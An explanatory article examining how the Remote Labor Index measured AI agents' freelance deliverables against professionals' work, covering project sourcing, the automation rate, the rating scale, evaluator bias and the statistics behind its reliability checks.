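# How the Remote Labor Index judged AI deliverables against human freelancers' work

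## The study, its projects and its headline measure

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests how much freelance computer work AI can do without human help. The researchers collected 240 projects that professionals had already finished, including floor plans, product animations and small web games. They gave the same instructions and files to six AI systems and had people compare the results with the professionals' versions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best of the six, a commercial product called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

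This percentage is the automation rate, the study's headline measure. It is the share of projects on which human evaluators judged the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. Every project counts equally, whatever its size, so 2.5% of 240 is six projects. By July 2026, newer systems had raised the top score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

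The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made the test with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations. Their paper, dated 28 October 2025, has 47 authors. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety is listed first and is one of six equal contributors. The five senior authors include Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, and Alexandr Wang, who worked on the study while at Scale AI.

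### Why whole freelance projects

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and takes many steps to finish a task without human guidance. It can write and run code, open files or call a separate image generator. In RLI, each agent started from a written brief, which described the work and the files to hand over. It had to produce a deliverable, the file or files that a client receives as the finished work. The agents had standing instructions not to ask questions.

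When the study began, AI models were improving quickly on many existing tests, but Mazeika and colleagues thought those gains showed little about automation. Exams of knowledge and reasoning contain no commissioned work. Tests built for agents mostly covered software engineering or basic computer use, such as finding something on a website. One recent test covered fairly simple tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, and models were close to human level on it. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that AI could help people with their work, which is a weaker claim than that it could take over a whole project. The Center for AI Safety made the same point in its newsletter when the Remote Labor Index came out, saying that scores on isolated skills are useful but do not measure AI's potential effect on the economy.

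Freelance work suited the purpose because a freelance job usually comes as a unit, with a brief, a price and a finished deliverable. When Scale AI announced the results, it described the question as whether an AI can be the freelancer, rather than an assistant that helps with parts of a project. Under the automation rate, an agent fails a job if it does most of the work well but leaves a competent person an hour of repairs. That is reasonable for a measure of full automation, but it means the 2.5% is not the share of freelance work in which AI is useful.

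The researchers also wanted a wider range of work than earlier tests covered. They organized their search by the job categories of Upwork, an online marketplace where clients hire freelancers. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video and animation, 3D modeling, graphic design, architecture, game development, audio production, data analysis, translation and contract law. Music composition makes up about 6% of the projects. The researchers left out some kinds of work that did not suit a standardized test.

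To compare RLI's mix of projects with the real market, Mazeika and colleagues had a language model sort the briefs into software, research and writing, and everything else. The "everything else" group made up a far larger share of RLI than of the earlier tests they compared it with, which put RLI much closer to Upwork. For Upwork itself, they sorted the names of the site's categories rather than a sample of jobs, and they acknowledge that the jobs lean more toward software than the category names do. The comparison therefore supports a claim about the range of work freelancers offer, but it is weaker evidence about how much of each kind clients buy.

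### What a project contains

Each project has a brief, a folder of input files, and a reference deliverable, which is the human professional's finished work. Evaluators judge the AI's deliverable by comparing it with the reference deliverable.

One project concerns the World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries by how satisfied people are with their lives. The client wanted an interactive dashboard on which visitors could explore why some countries score higher than others. The brief called for a world map that shaded each country according to its score and showed its name and exact value when a visitor hovered or clicked. A second chart, beside or beneath the map, had to highlight whichever country the visitor chose on the map. The client supplied one file, a spreadsheet with the scores and their components, and the freelancer was to use no other source for them. The deliverable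 was a self-contained package of web files. Anyone can check most of these requirements by opening the dashboard and clicking. The brief also asked for an intuitive design that suited the theme of happiness, and two careful people could disagree about whether a dashboard met that requirement.

Other projects require the worker to derive more from the inputs. One client supplied five pictures of a set of earbuds and its charging case, and asked for five short animated advertisements along with the 3D models. The clips had to present features such as the silicone tips and a stem that swaps out for a replaceable battery. The worker has to infer the product's shape from the pictures, model it in 3D, animate it and render it convincingly.

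An apartment project was even larger. The freelancer received a scanned floor plan, site photographs and a sheet of measurements, and had to produce three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views, and six furniture layouts for the apartment. The client also wanted lighting, electrical and floor-finish plans for the chosen layout, and a clean technical drawing traced from the scan. A single RLI project can therefore contain a dozen or more pieces of work that must be consistent with one another.

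The professional who made each reference deliverable also supplied the brief and the input files. This gives some assurance that the job was possible with the information provided, since somebody had already done it. The researchers then put every brief into the same format, with one section each for the work, the materials and the files to hand over. For projects from freelancers, they kept the client's original phrasing where they could.

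### Where the reference work came from

To find the projects, the researchers posted a job on Upwork for each suitable category and hired freelancers to send samples of their past work. They recruited 358 people with verified accounts. On average, these freelancers had worked 2,341 hours on the site over 89 jobs and had earned $23,364 there. They were experienced, though the averages come to only about $10 per hour worked. The human standard in RLI is ordinary professional work from an online marketplace rather than the output of a leading design studio.

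The freelancers supplied 550 projects and received between $15 and $200 for each, with an average of $41. These payments were for existing samples and do not reflect what clients originally paid for the work. Freelancers had to confirm that they had the right to sell it. When they made the work, they did not know that it would be compared with an AI's, so they had no reason to put in more or less effort than usual. However, they chose which samples to send, and some may have chosen work they were proud of. This would raise the human standard a little, but Mazeika and colleagues do not report any attempt to measure it.

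A smaller group of projects came from elsewhere. The researchers wanted some of the rarer work that falls outside Upwork's categories, so they hired freelancers for additional samples and commissioned a few pieces, which gave them 7 projects. They added another 33 by searching online for good examples of digital work. They wrote to the creators for permission and asked how long the work had taken and what it was worth.

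The 207 projects from the main Upwork search bring the total to 247, seven more than the final set. The researchers don't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the counts by source were made before a last round of removals, which the researchers describe.

The researchers removed well over half of the 550 samples during several rounds of review, including projects with incomplete briefs and projects with files that their viewing software could not display. In the projects they kept, they blurred clients' faces and replaced real company names and logos with invented ones. If a freelancer had sent a screenshot or a low-resolution image as an input, they asked for a better copy. They also converted some files to other formats so that evaluators could open them in a web browser.

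Mazeika and colleagues also checked that each reference deliverable completed its brief to a level that a reasonable client would accept. A client had paid for most of these deliverables, and in many cases the researchers treat that payment as enough to show the work was acceptable. Payment is good evidence, and better than most tests of this kind have, although clients sometimes pay for flawed work. For the remaining projects, including the specially commissioned ones, the evidence is the researchers' own inspection.

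### How large the projects are

The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours to complete a project, and a median of 11.5 hours. The mean price was $632.60 and the median was $200. The means are higher because of a few very large jobs, the biggest of which took 450 hours and cost $22,500. Time and price each roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. Most projects are therefore clustered at the low end, with a long tail of larger ones. Longer projects tended to cost more, with a correlation of 0.785 between the logarithms of time and price.

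| | Mean | Median | Largest | Share of projects with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion time | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours | 450 hours | 84% |
| Price | $632.60 | $200 | $22,500 | 95% |

The mean time for these tasks is more than double that of the earlier benchmarks with which Mazeika and colleagues compared them. It also matches what they found on Upwork in 275 jobs completed by a random sample of 60 freelancers.

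The professionals reported all the times and prices themselves. Many gave round numbers, and where someone gave a range, the researchers took the midpoint. The researchers had neither figure for 5% of projects, but kept those projects because the work was good. A "price" is either what a freelancer earned for the job or the professional's estimate of a fair price for redoing the work from scratch. Some of the $143,991 total is therefore an estimate, although Scale AI's announcement describes it as money that the original freelancers earned. The total also seems to leave out the projects without a price, since dividing it by the mean of $632.60 gives about 228 projects, or 95% of 240. The researchers did not adjust for inflation, though most of the projects with a known date were at most five years old.

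None of this affects the automation rate, which doesn't include time or money, but it does affect two secondary measures. One of them, "dollars earned", adds up the prices of the human work for the projects that an agent passed. Manus earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the total. That is about half the share of projects it passed, so those projects were cheaper than average.

The other measure, which the researchers call autoflation, tracks how much AI lowers the cost of buying all the projects. They add up the cost of the cheapest acceptable way to complete each project, human or AI, and compare the sum with the all-human total. They treat an AI that fails a project as having an infinite cost, so they use the human price for that project. If an agent passed a $200 project at a cost of $2, for example, it would save $198 and lower the cost of the whole set by about 0.14%.

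### The private and the public projects

The researchers have published 10 of the projects and keep the other 230 private, mainly to avoid contamination. AI models learn from text and images on the internet, and a model that had seen a project and its solution in training could reproduce the answer without being able to do the work. Keeping the projects private also protects the clients whose material appears in the files. According to Mazeika and colleagues, none of the project descriptions can be found with a search engine, but parts of some reference deliverables from outside Upwork are online, so the researchers supply a list of websites to block.

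The 10 public projects, together with the freely available code of the viewing software, let outsiders see what a brief looks like and how evaluators inspect a deliverable. They are too few for anyone to reproduce the scores. Readers depend for those on the two organizations that built the test. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, for instance, takes its results from their public leaderboards. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

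According to the paper and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, all the scores are based on the private set of 230 projects. Yet the leaderboard lists Manus at 2.50%, which is exactly 6 out of 240. Out of 230, six passes would give 2.61% and five would give 2.17%. The other scores on the leaderboard also fit 240. Either the scorers counted the public projects too, or they divided passes on the private set by the size of the full set. The difference is about a tenth of a percentage point, which is trivial for a score this close to zero.

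## What counted as a pass

Mazeika and colleagues first tried to score the projects with rubrics, which are lists of requirements scored separately. A rubric for the World Happiness dashboard might include a shaded map, a country name that appears on hovering, and a second chart linked to the map. In early trials, they found that rubrics often failed to show whether an agent had completed the project. A deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, particularly in work like design, where quality is hard to specify. For example, evaluators later rejected some web games that worked but had graphics too poor for professional work.

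### Why the rubrics fell short

Mazeika and colleagues give no figures from these trials and no sample rubrics, so readers can't tell how often the problem arose or whether better rubrics would have solved it. University teachers have met the same problem. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, describes student work that does well on every criterion but strikes the grader as mediocre overall, and work that a grader finds brilliant although it isn't outstanding on each criterion. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that graders recognize the problem but not how common it is.

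Part of Sadler's explanation is that any list of criteria is only a sample. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while one collection drawn from such lists had more than 50. A short list will miss something that matters in at least some of the work, and a grader who keeps to the list can't take it into account. The risk of missing something is probably greater in RLI, where a single project can combine 3D models, animation and technical drawings.

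Bad weighting can also make a rubric fail even when it contains the right items. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives the example of a memo that must recommend whether to freeze a project for review. The faulty rubric awards five points for the correct filename, five for reporting a particular number, five for clear headings, and one for making the right recommendation. A memo with no recommendation could score 15 out of 16.

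The best experimental evidence on this question comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practicing lawyers scored some responses with expert-written rubrics and judged others in pairs, choosing the one they preferred. The researchers measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a correlation on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Paired comparisons averaged 0.908 and took less than half as long as rubric scoring, which averaged 0.150. The gap was much smaller on a measure based on individual judgments, with 0.669 for comparisons and 0.542 for rubrics.

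This supports Mazeika and colleagues' choice, since their evaluators also compare whole pieces of work. But the lawyers were ranking AI outputs against each other, and a ranking doesn't show whether even the best one is good enough to use. RLI is meant to measure that, so its evaluators also consider whether a client would accept the work.

The early trials gave Mazeika and colleagues a good reason not to rely on rubrics alone, but they don't show that rubrics were useless. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for AI models, concludes that rubrics can usually separate poor responses from acceptable ones but have more trouble separating good from excellent. RLI's pass mark is closer to the boundary between poor and acceptable. A mixed method might also have worked. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for written legal answers,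 suggests adding a limited overall judgment to a rubric, although it notes that such hybrids still need testing.

### The overall judgment that replaced them

Mazeika and colleagues modeled their replacement on how reviewers assess scientific papers and grant applications. An evaluator reads the brief, looks through the input files and studies the reference deliverable. The evaluator then compares it with the AI's deliverable, opening whichever files seem important until confident of a verdict, gives the whole project one rating and writes a justification. Mazeika and colleagues say this lets trained evaluators find major problems quickly, without working through a long list.

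The disadvantage of the holistic method is that outsiders can see less of how evaluators reached a verdict. A completed rubric shows which requirements the work met and how much each one counted. Without one, two evaluators could fail the same animation, one for its timing and the other for its drawing, and their ratings would be identical. The written justifications partly make up for this, and the researchers used them to sort failures by type, for instance. But a justification explains a conclusion the evaluator has already reached, and it may not cover everything that influenced them. Sadler, who favors reconsidering holistic grading, accepts that it can leave the basis of a judgment more or less private.

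The lack of a published rubric and list of scores matters more in RLI because most of its projects are private. These would at least have shown readers what the researchers required. Without them, readers have to infer the standard mainly from the wording of the rating scale and its accompanying instructions.

### The three-point scale and the vote

Evaluators rate the AI's deliverable from 1 to 3. Scale AI's leaderboard labels the ratings as failing, meeting and exceeding the standard, but the full definitions are more specific:

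| Rating | What the evaluator concludes about the AI's deliverable | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It satisfies the brief less well than the reference deliverable, or its quality is significantly lower, such that a reasonable client would not accept it | No |
| 2 | It satisfies the brief as well as the reference deliverable, and a reasonable client would accept it | Yes |
| 3 | It meets the conditions for a 2 and is better than the reference deliverable in overall quality | Yes |

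The automation rate is then a simple percentage:

Automation rate = (projects rated 2 or 3 ÷ all projects) × 100

The difference between a 2 and a 3 doesn't affect this number. The researchers kept the ratings separate because they needed the distinction for their Elo scores, which rank the agents against one another, and because it could become informative once AI work is often close to the human level.

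Three people evaluate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. Suppose an agent designs a logo and the evaluators rate it 1, 2 and 2. The project passes because two of them think the logo meets the standard. If the ratings are 1, 1 and 3, the project fails, even though one evaluator preferred the AI's logo to the professional's. An average would treat the two logos as equal, since both sets of ratings add up to 5.

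A project with ratings of 1, 2 and 3 is harder to settle because no rating has a majority. Mazeika and colleagues count a three-way split as a tie in the Elo comparisons, but they don't give a rule for the automation rate. The most natural approach would be to count passes and fails, and the project would then pass by two votes to one. It would also pass if the split were treated as a tie with the human. Only a stricter rule, such as requiring two identical ratings, would fail it. Each project is worth about 0.4 percentage points, and agents had so few passes in October 2025 that one or two such splits could have changed an agent's score noticeably.

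### Matching the professional and satisfying the client

A rating of 2 combines two tests, one against the professional's work and one against what a reasonable client would accept.

The first test compares the AI's work with a freelancer's actual deliverable, so the standard varies by project. The AI has to match exceptional work if the freelancer did an exceptional job for a modest fee, but adequate work is enough if the freelancer's was merely adequate. The researchers had checked that every reference deliverable was acceptable to a reasonable client, so anything that truly matches one should be acceptable too. In principle, this makes the first test at least as demanding as the second.

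For the second test, Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client who had commissioned the project, not by their own taste. An evaluator who dislikes bright colors should still pass a bright children's poster if the client would have been happy with it. The client's perspective can also make the verdict harsher. If a brief asks for a logo in vector format, which stays sharp at any size, an ordinary image file may look identical on screen but be of little use to a client who wants to print it on a banner. The training materials warned evaluators about this mistake.

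No real client took part in these judgments, and people may differ about what a reasonable client would accept. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an outside review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that little is known about what helps evaluators think like a customer with money at stake instead of reacting to surface features. They quote only the general instruction to adopt a reasonable client's perspective. The appendix to the Remote Labor Index paper adds some detail about the training but no worked example of a borderline case.

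Evaluators judge whether the deliverable is acceptable as the work the client ordered, without considering its price. An actual client would probably consider price too, and one with a small budget might gladly take a slightly weaker animation if it cost a few dollars instead of several hundred.

### Work that is acceptable but slightly worse

The definitions don't make clear how to score work that a client would accept but that is somewhat worse than the professional's. In the earbud advertisement project, for example, an agent's five clips might show every feature the client listed but have slightly less convincing lighting than the freelancer's. The quality isn't *significantly* lower, so the clips don't seem to deserve a 1, and they arguably satisfy the brief as well as the reference deliverable does, so a 2 seems right.

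If the lighting were just as good but the agent left out the small left and right markings, which the brief lists among the key features, the client might still accept the clips. But they would satisfy the brief less well than the freelancer's, which rules out a 2. The words about the client refusing the work can be read as applying only to the part of the definition of a 1 about lower quality, in which case the clips get a 1. If those words apply to the whole definition, neither rating fits.

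Other descriptions of the standard don't settle whether a deliverable had to match the human's work or be acceptable to a client. Mazeika and colleagues define the automation rate by whether the AI completes the project at least as well as the human. They later explain this as meaning that a reasonable client would accept the result, as though the two tests were the same. Scale AI combines the tests in a single question, which seems to treat a deliverable as acceptable if it matches the reference deliverable. The Center for AI Safety has described the measure both as the quality a paying client would accept and as a win or tie against the professional.

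Most of these phrases favor the stricter reading, under which acceptable but inferior work fails. Work that is worse than the professional's neither wins nor ties. But the scale has no rating for "acceptable, but not as good", so evaluators had to put such work in another category, and they may not all have chosen the same one.

This probably had little effect on the first results. Mazeika and colleagues say that AI deliverables at the time often had glaring errors, and work with a glaring error would score 1 on either reading. The wording matters more as agents improve. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety discussed a ring designed by Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. The client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model and as realistic images in two colors of gold. The Center thought the ring was much better than earlier AI attempts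 but, on closer examination, still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone had a simple rounded shape that suggested little effort. It concluded that a client would not accept the ring as finished work.

Many people buying a ring would not notice the shape of the prongs in a picture. If this example is typical, the "reasonable client" in RLI inspects the work closely and expects a professional finish. That standard is defensible for commissioned work, but it is more demanding than the phrase may suggest.

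### Flaws in the human work

The professionals' deliverables were not perfect either, so evaluators were instructed to view each one within what Mazeika and colleagues call a zone of acceptable error. If the human work had minor flaws or lacked a non-critical part, the AI's work could have similar shortcomings without losing marks.

Suppose a brief asks for a floor plan with every dimension labeled, and the client accepts the freelancer's plan even though the freelancer forgot to label a closet. An agent that also leaves a closet unlabeled would not fail for it, although both plans would lose points under a strict rubric based on the brief. The rule therefore avoids holding the AI to a requirement that the professional did not meet.

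The instruction excuses only omissions similar to those in the human work, and it does not specify how to judge different flaws. An agent might label the closet correctly but misspell the name of a room that the freelancer spelled correctly. An evaluator would have to weigh one mistake against the other, which is easier with a single overall judgment than with separate scores.

Some freelancers' reference deliverables had extra features that the researchers had left out of the brief. An evaluator who saw these features could easily think that the AI's version was incomplete. In these cases, a short on-screen note instructed the evaluator to ignore the extra features and stressed that the AI's deliverable should not include them. Fewer than 20 of the projects had evaluator notes of any kind, so this correction was not a general part of the method.

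### One critical flaw was enough

If evaluators found a critical flaw that made a deliverable clearly unusable, they were to stop inspecting it and fail the project. One agent's attempt at a ring redesign, which Scale AI described when it announced the results, seems to have had such a flaw. The client had supplied a picture of a ring and wanted a different cut of diamond in it. The agent ignored the picture and generated images of two new rings, neither of which was the client's. They looked amateurish and did not match each other.

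The rule saves time without changing the result in cases like this, because the deliverable would fail even if the rest of it were good. But an evaluator who mistakes a harmless oddity for a critical flaw will stop before seeing the rest, although the other two evaluators may outvote them.

An evaluator who stops after finding that a video is corrupted will not discover that the music was also wrong. The written justifications can therefore correctly explain why a deliverable failed but omit some of its faults, which makes them less reliable as a count of everything the agents did badly.

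### Where the standard is strict and where it is lenient

The strictest feature of the standard is that an agent gets no credit for part of a project. Suppose the apartment job had 12 parts, all essential, and an agent had a 90% chance of doing each one acceptably. If the chances were independent, the agent would do all 12 acceptably only about 28% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real faults are not independent and an evaluator may forgive a weak part, but it shows how an agent could do most parts well and still have a low automation rate.

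The agent also has only one attempt. Brand and Burnham note that human work often involves a lot of back-and-forth, in which a client explains what they want and gives feedback on the work. A freelancer who sends a draft with the wrong shade of blue can usually correct it the next day. In RLI, the agent can't correct it after handing it over, and the project fails if the mistake makes the work unacceptable.

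In other respects the standard is fairly generous. The AI's work only has to equal the professional's, and it can pass even if one of the three evaluators rejects it. It can have the same minor flaws as the professional's work, and it doesn't have to follow every line of the brief exactly if the human version didn't either. These allowances only help work that is already close to the professional's, so they could do little for a deliverable with a missing file or a video that stopped after a few seconds.

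## Who judged the work, and how reliable the verdicts were

Mazeika and colleagues had the AI's versions of the projects judged by people they describe as "trained workers and subject experts," not by the clients who had originally ordered the projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety wrote that its partners at Scale Labs run the evaluations. Scale Labs is part of Scale AI, one of the two organizations that built the test.

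### What is known about the evaluators

Neither the paper nor Scale AI's launch announcement gives the number of evaluators, their pay or their qualifications. The paper does report how many freelancers supplied the projects, what they received and how much they had worked on Upwork.

The most important missing detail is whether evaluators judged projects in their own fields. According to Scale AI's leaderboard, the work needs domain experts, for example to decide whether an architectural plan is correct. But Mazeika and colleagues write that evaluating a deliverable often requires learning on the job. This suggests that some evaluators judged kinds of work they didn't know well, since an architect, for example, would have little to learn before checking the floor plan in the apartment project.

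How much an evaluator's lack of training matters depends on the project. People who buy logos are rarely designers, so a careful layperson can judge a logo reasonably well in the client's place. But someone who can't read a language can't tell whether a translation into it is any good. A client who can't read it either may accept a bad translation at first, but will hear about it from readers later. Contract law and technical drawing raise the same difficulty. In these fields, an untrained evaluator would probably miss real faults more often than imagine false ones, and so would pass work that should have failed.

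### How an evaluation worked

Before starting, evaluators had to go through videos and documents on the procedure and its common pitfalls. They then worked in a web-based viewer that Mazeika and colleagues had built. It can display dozens of file types, including spreadsheets, videos, sheet music, layered Photoshop images and architectural models, and can run websites and small games. Evaluators therefore all see a project in the same way, without needing professional software.

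The viewer is an imperfect substitute for that software. For instance, it has limited support for complex layer effects in Photoshop files, so an image could look different to an evaluator than to a client who opened it in Photoshop. The researchers did give the agents a list of supported formats before the agents began work.

Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project, from reading the brief to writing the reasons for the rating. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, and a few went over the limit.

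Twenty minutes is short for the largest projects. The apartment brief required at least 19 images, layouts and drawings, which makes 38 with the freelancer's versions. An evaluator who looked at all of them would have about half a minute for each, even without reading the brief.

In practice, evaluators did not need to open everything, and one unusable part could be enough to fail the project. A fail after a short inspection is therefore more reliable than a pass. An evaluator who finds a corrupted video after two minutes can be fairly sure of the verdict. Passing an apartment design after 20 minutes is riskier, because the evaluator may have missed a door that opens into a bathtub. A hasty evaluator can also wrongly fail a project by overlooking a file in a subfolder and concluding that the work is incomplete.

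Mazeika and colleagues chose the limit after preliminary tests and found it adequate for nearly all projects. They attribute the speed to the obvious errors in most AI work at the time, and expect evaluations to take longer as agents improve. They don't say whether passes took longer than fails, which would help show how closely evaluators looked at the work they accepted.

The reported number of evaluations is also slightly inconsistent. The main description of the method gives three independent evaluations per deliverable, with the majority deciding, but a note on evaluation times gives two or three. Perhaps a third evaluator took part only when the first two disagreed, as in the researchers' comparisons between agents. This would save time without changing any verdicts, since two evaluators who agree already form a majority.

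At the average speed, three evaluations of all 240 projects still take about 137 hours per agent. Scale AI's leaderboard lists this as a limitation of RLI because it makes frequent testing of new agents difficult.

### Evaluators knew which work was the AI's

The evaluation was not blind. The instructions presented the human's work as the reference and the AI's as the alternative. The evaluators' training also included a list of faults common in AI work, such as unreadable text inside images and objects that change appearance from one file to the next.

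Knowing which work came from an AI, and being trained with a list of what AI gets wrong, could have made evaluators harsher. Someone who expects AI work to be poor may look harder for faults, or may see carelessness in a slightly odd shadow that they would miss in a freelancer's picture. Low expectations could also make an evaluator too generous, accepting an ordinary animation because it is surprisingly good for an AI. Harsher judgment seems more likely, since the training directed attention to AI's faults, but no published measurement settles the question.

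The list has a good justification, however, because the faults on it are real and many are easy to miss. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety described an attempt at the apartment project by GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The attempt included an attractive picture of the new bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator who knew that AI deliverables often have this kind of mismatch would be more likely to open the model and find the problem, which a client would have discovered eventually.

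Blinding the evaluators would also have been difficult under the rules. They needed to know which deliverable was the human's because it set the quality standard and showed which minor flaws to excuse. With two unlabeled versions, they could have judged which was better, but not whether the AI's met the professional standard.

Mazeika and colleagues could have measured the bias without changing the procedure, by hiring a second freelancer to do some of the projects and substituting that work for the AI's while letting evaluators assume an AI had made it. They don't report doing this. If evaluators had rejected much of the freelancer's work, that would have suggested the test was harder to pass than its description implies. This check would also have shown what score a competent human gets, which may be well below 100%, since a second freelancer could easily interpret a brief differently from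 the first.

Bias from evaluators' expectations about AI probably had little effect on the October 2025 results. It could change the verdict on a deliverable close to the standard, but was unlikely to change it on one with corrupted files or half the work missing. Few deliverables were close to the standard at the time. As more of them get close, the bias can affect the score more.

### Two checks on the verdicts

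Mazeika and colleagues checked for both kinds of mistake. They audited every pass by hand to catch deliverables that should have failed. The reported scores imply 27 passes, few enough to check individually, out of 1,680 attempts by six agents, one of which they ran in two versions.

Only six of Manus's projects passed, so one wrong pass would have changed its score by a sixth. The audit makes such a mistake much less likely. The researchers did not report how many passes they overturned. That number would have shown how often the ordinary procedure passed bad work.

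The audit could only lower the scores, because it covered only deliverables that had passed. To look for false negatives (deliverables that failed but should have passed), two of the paper's authors picked 50 projects at random and judged one AI deliverable from each. They found none. From this, Mazeika and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the false-negative rate is at most 5.8%.

The 5.8% comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the verdicts are false negatives. The chance that one randomly chosen verdict is not a false negative is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of the 50 is a false negative is (1 − *p*)^50. If *p* is large, a clean sample would be very surprising. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean sample has fallen to 5%:

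(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

Lower rates are consistent with finding no false negatives among the 50. The two authors would have had a 36% chance of that result if 2% of verdicts were false negatives, and about a 61% chance if 1% were.

The 5.8% upper limit on the error rate is less reassuring here than it would be for most purposes, because it is more than twice the best score, Manus's 2.5%. If 5.8% of the verdicts on Manus's 234 failed projects were wrong, it should have passed about 14 more, and its true automation rate would be roughly 8%.

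This is an extreme case, not an estimate. The two authors found no errors, so their sample gives no sign that the rate is close to the limit, but it was too small to rule that out. To bring the limit down to 1%, they would have needed about 300 cases with no false negatives. The sample also seems to have mixed deliverables from different agents, so the limit applies to their average error rate, and the rate for Manus alone could be higher or lower.

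The term "false-negative rate" can be misleading here, because Mazeika and colleagues give the share of checked verdicts that were wrong. In medicine, the term usually means the share of sick people whom a test wrongly clears. The equivalent for RLI would be the share of good deliverables that evaluators wrongly failed. In the extreme case above, Manus would have produced about 20 acceptable deliverables and evaluators would have rejected 14 of them, a false-negative rate of 70% in the medical sense. The sample can't rule this out, because it probably contained hardly any acceptable work.

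Both checks also share a weakness with the original evaluations. The authors presumably knew which deliverable was the AI's, and they had helped write the standard. If the evaluators were consistently too strict, the authors may have been too strict in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whether the two authors saw the original verdicts before making their own, and judging without seeing them would have been a better test.

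Despite these weaknesses, the main result is secure, because even in the most extreme case the best agent would have failed more than nine projects in ten. The check gives much less support to the exact figure of 2.5%, which is also subject to sampling error because the test used 240 projects.

### What the 94.4% agreement means

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time under the final instructions, which is the paper's most prominent evidence of reliability. The researchers had revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of the projects.

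High agreement between evaluators is easy to reach when nearly every deliverable fails. Two evaluators who failed every deliverable without opening a file would agree 100% of the time. If each instead passed 2.5% of the deliverables at random, both would fail a given deliverable with a probability of 0.975², and both would pass it with a probability of 0.025². They would then agree about 95% of the time, which is slightly more than the agreement that Mazeika and colleagues report.

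Statisticians therefore often correct agreement for chance. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, explains in its *Unjournal data update* that most methods for doing this start from how often evaluators give each rating. If two people use six ratings equally often, they will agree by chance one time in six, so 94% agreement would be remarkable. When only two outcomes are possible and very few deliverables pass, though, 94% may be close to what chance would produce.

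A common correction is:

Corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 1 if evaluators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Mazeika and colleagues don't report this result, how often individual evaluators passed a deliverable, or the formula behind the 94.4%, so any correction has to rest on assumptions. The table shows how the result depends on the share of deliverables that each evaluator passed, assuming that 94.4% is the share of cases in which two evaluators gave the same verdict, pass or fail.

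| Share each evaluator passed | Agreement by chance | Corrected agreement | If one evaluator passed a deliverable, chance that another did too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 | 7% |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 | 30% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 | 44% |

The row for 4% is probably the closest. When two evaluators disagree, exactly one has passed the deliverable. The average evaluator's pass rate is therefore half the rate of disagreement, or 2.8%, plus the share of deliverables that both passed. The final scores imply that a majority of evaluators passed 1.6% of deliverables, and only those can have two passing votes. If all three evaluators passed each of these, the individual pass rate was about 4.4%. If the vote was always two to one, it was about 3.3%. The corrected agreement would then lie between 0.13 and 0.34. It could be higher if the audit overturned many passes, because more deliverables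 would have had a majority before the audit.

On these assumptions, if one evaluator failed a deliverable, another would also fail it about 97% of the time. Evaluators agreed much less about passes. At a pass rate of 4%, a second evaluator would agree with only three out of ten. Most deliverables that at least one evaluator passed would have failed because the others disagreed.

A low corrected figure does not prove that the evaluators were careless. When passes are rare, a high score is hard to get because a handful of disagreements counts heavily against a handful of agreements. The same evaluators could get a much higher figure with a more even mix of good and bad work. But the calculation does show that the 94.4% mostly reflects the large number of easy failures and contains little information about the difficult cases.

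A different formula would also change the result. If 94.4% is the share of deliverables on which all three evaluators agreed, then any two of them agreed about 96% of the time. Scale AI writes on its leaderboard that the 94.4% "is achieved using a majority vote from three independent evaluators," which confuses the matter further, because a majority vote settles disagreements but doesn't make evaluators agree more often.

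Mazeika and colleagues did compare agreement with chance for their other type of evaluation, in which evaluators decided which of two AI deliverables was better or called them equal. Evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for random answers. Corrected for chance, that agreement is about 0.36, slightly higher than the most likely values for the pass verdicts, even though the raw figure is much lower than the 94.4% for those verdicts. Evaluators preferred opposite deliverables only 5.9% of the time.

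The researchers' two audits are better evidence than the agreement figure because somebody looked at the deliverable again and asked whether the verdict was right. Agreement shows that evaluators apply a standard consistently, but they would also agree perfectly if they all misunderstood the brief in the same way. The audit of passes also covered the cases for which the agreement figure is least informative.

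### Whether the checks still hold for newer agents

These figures all come from the October 2025 study, in which obvious errors made most verdicts easy. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less as AI work became more complex, and suggested that more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations could compensate.

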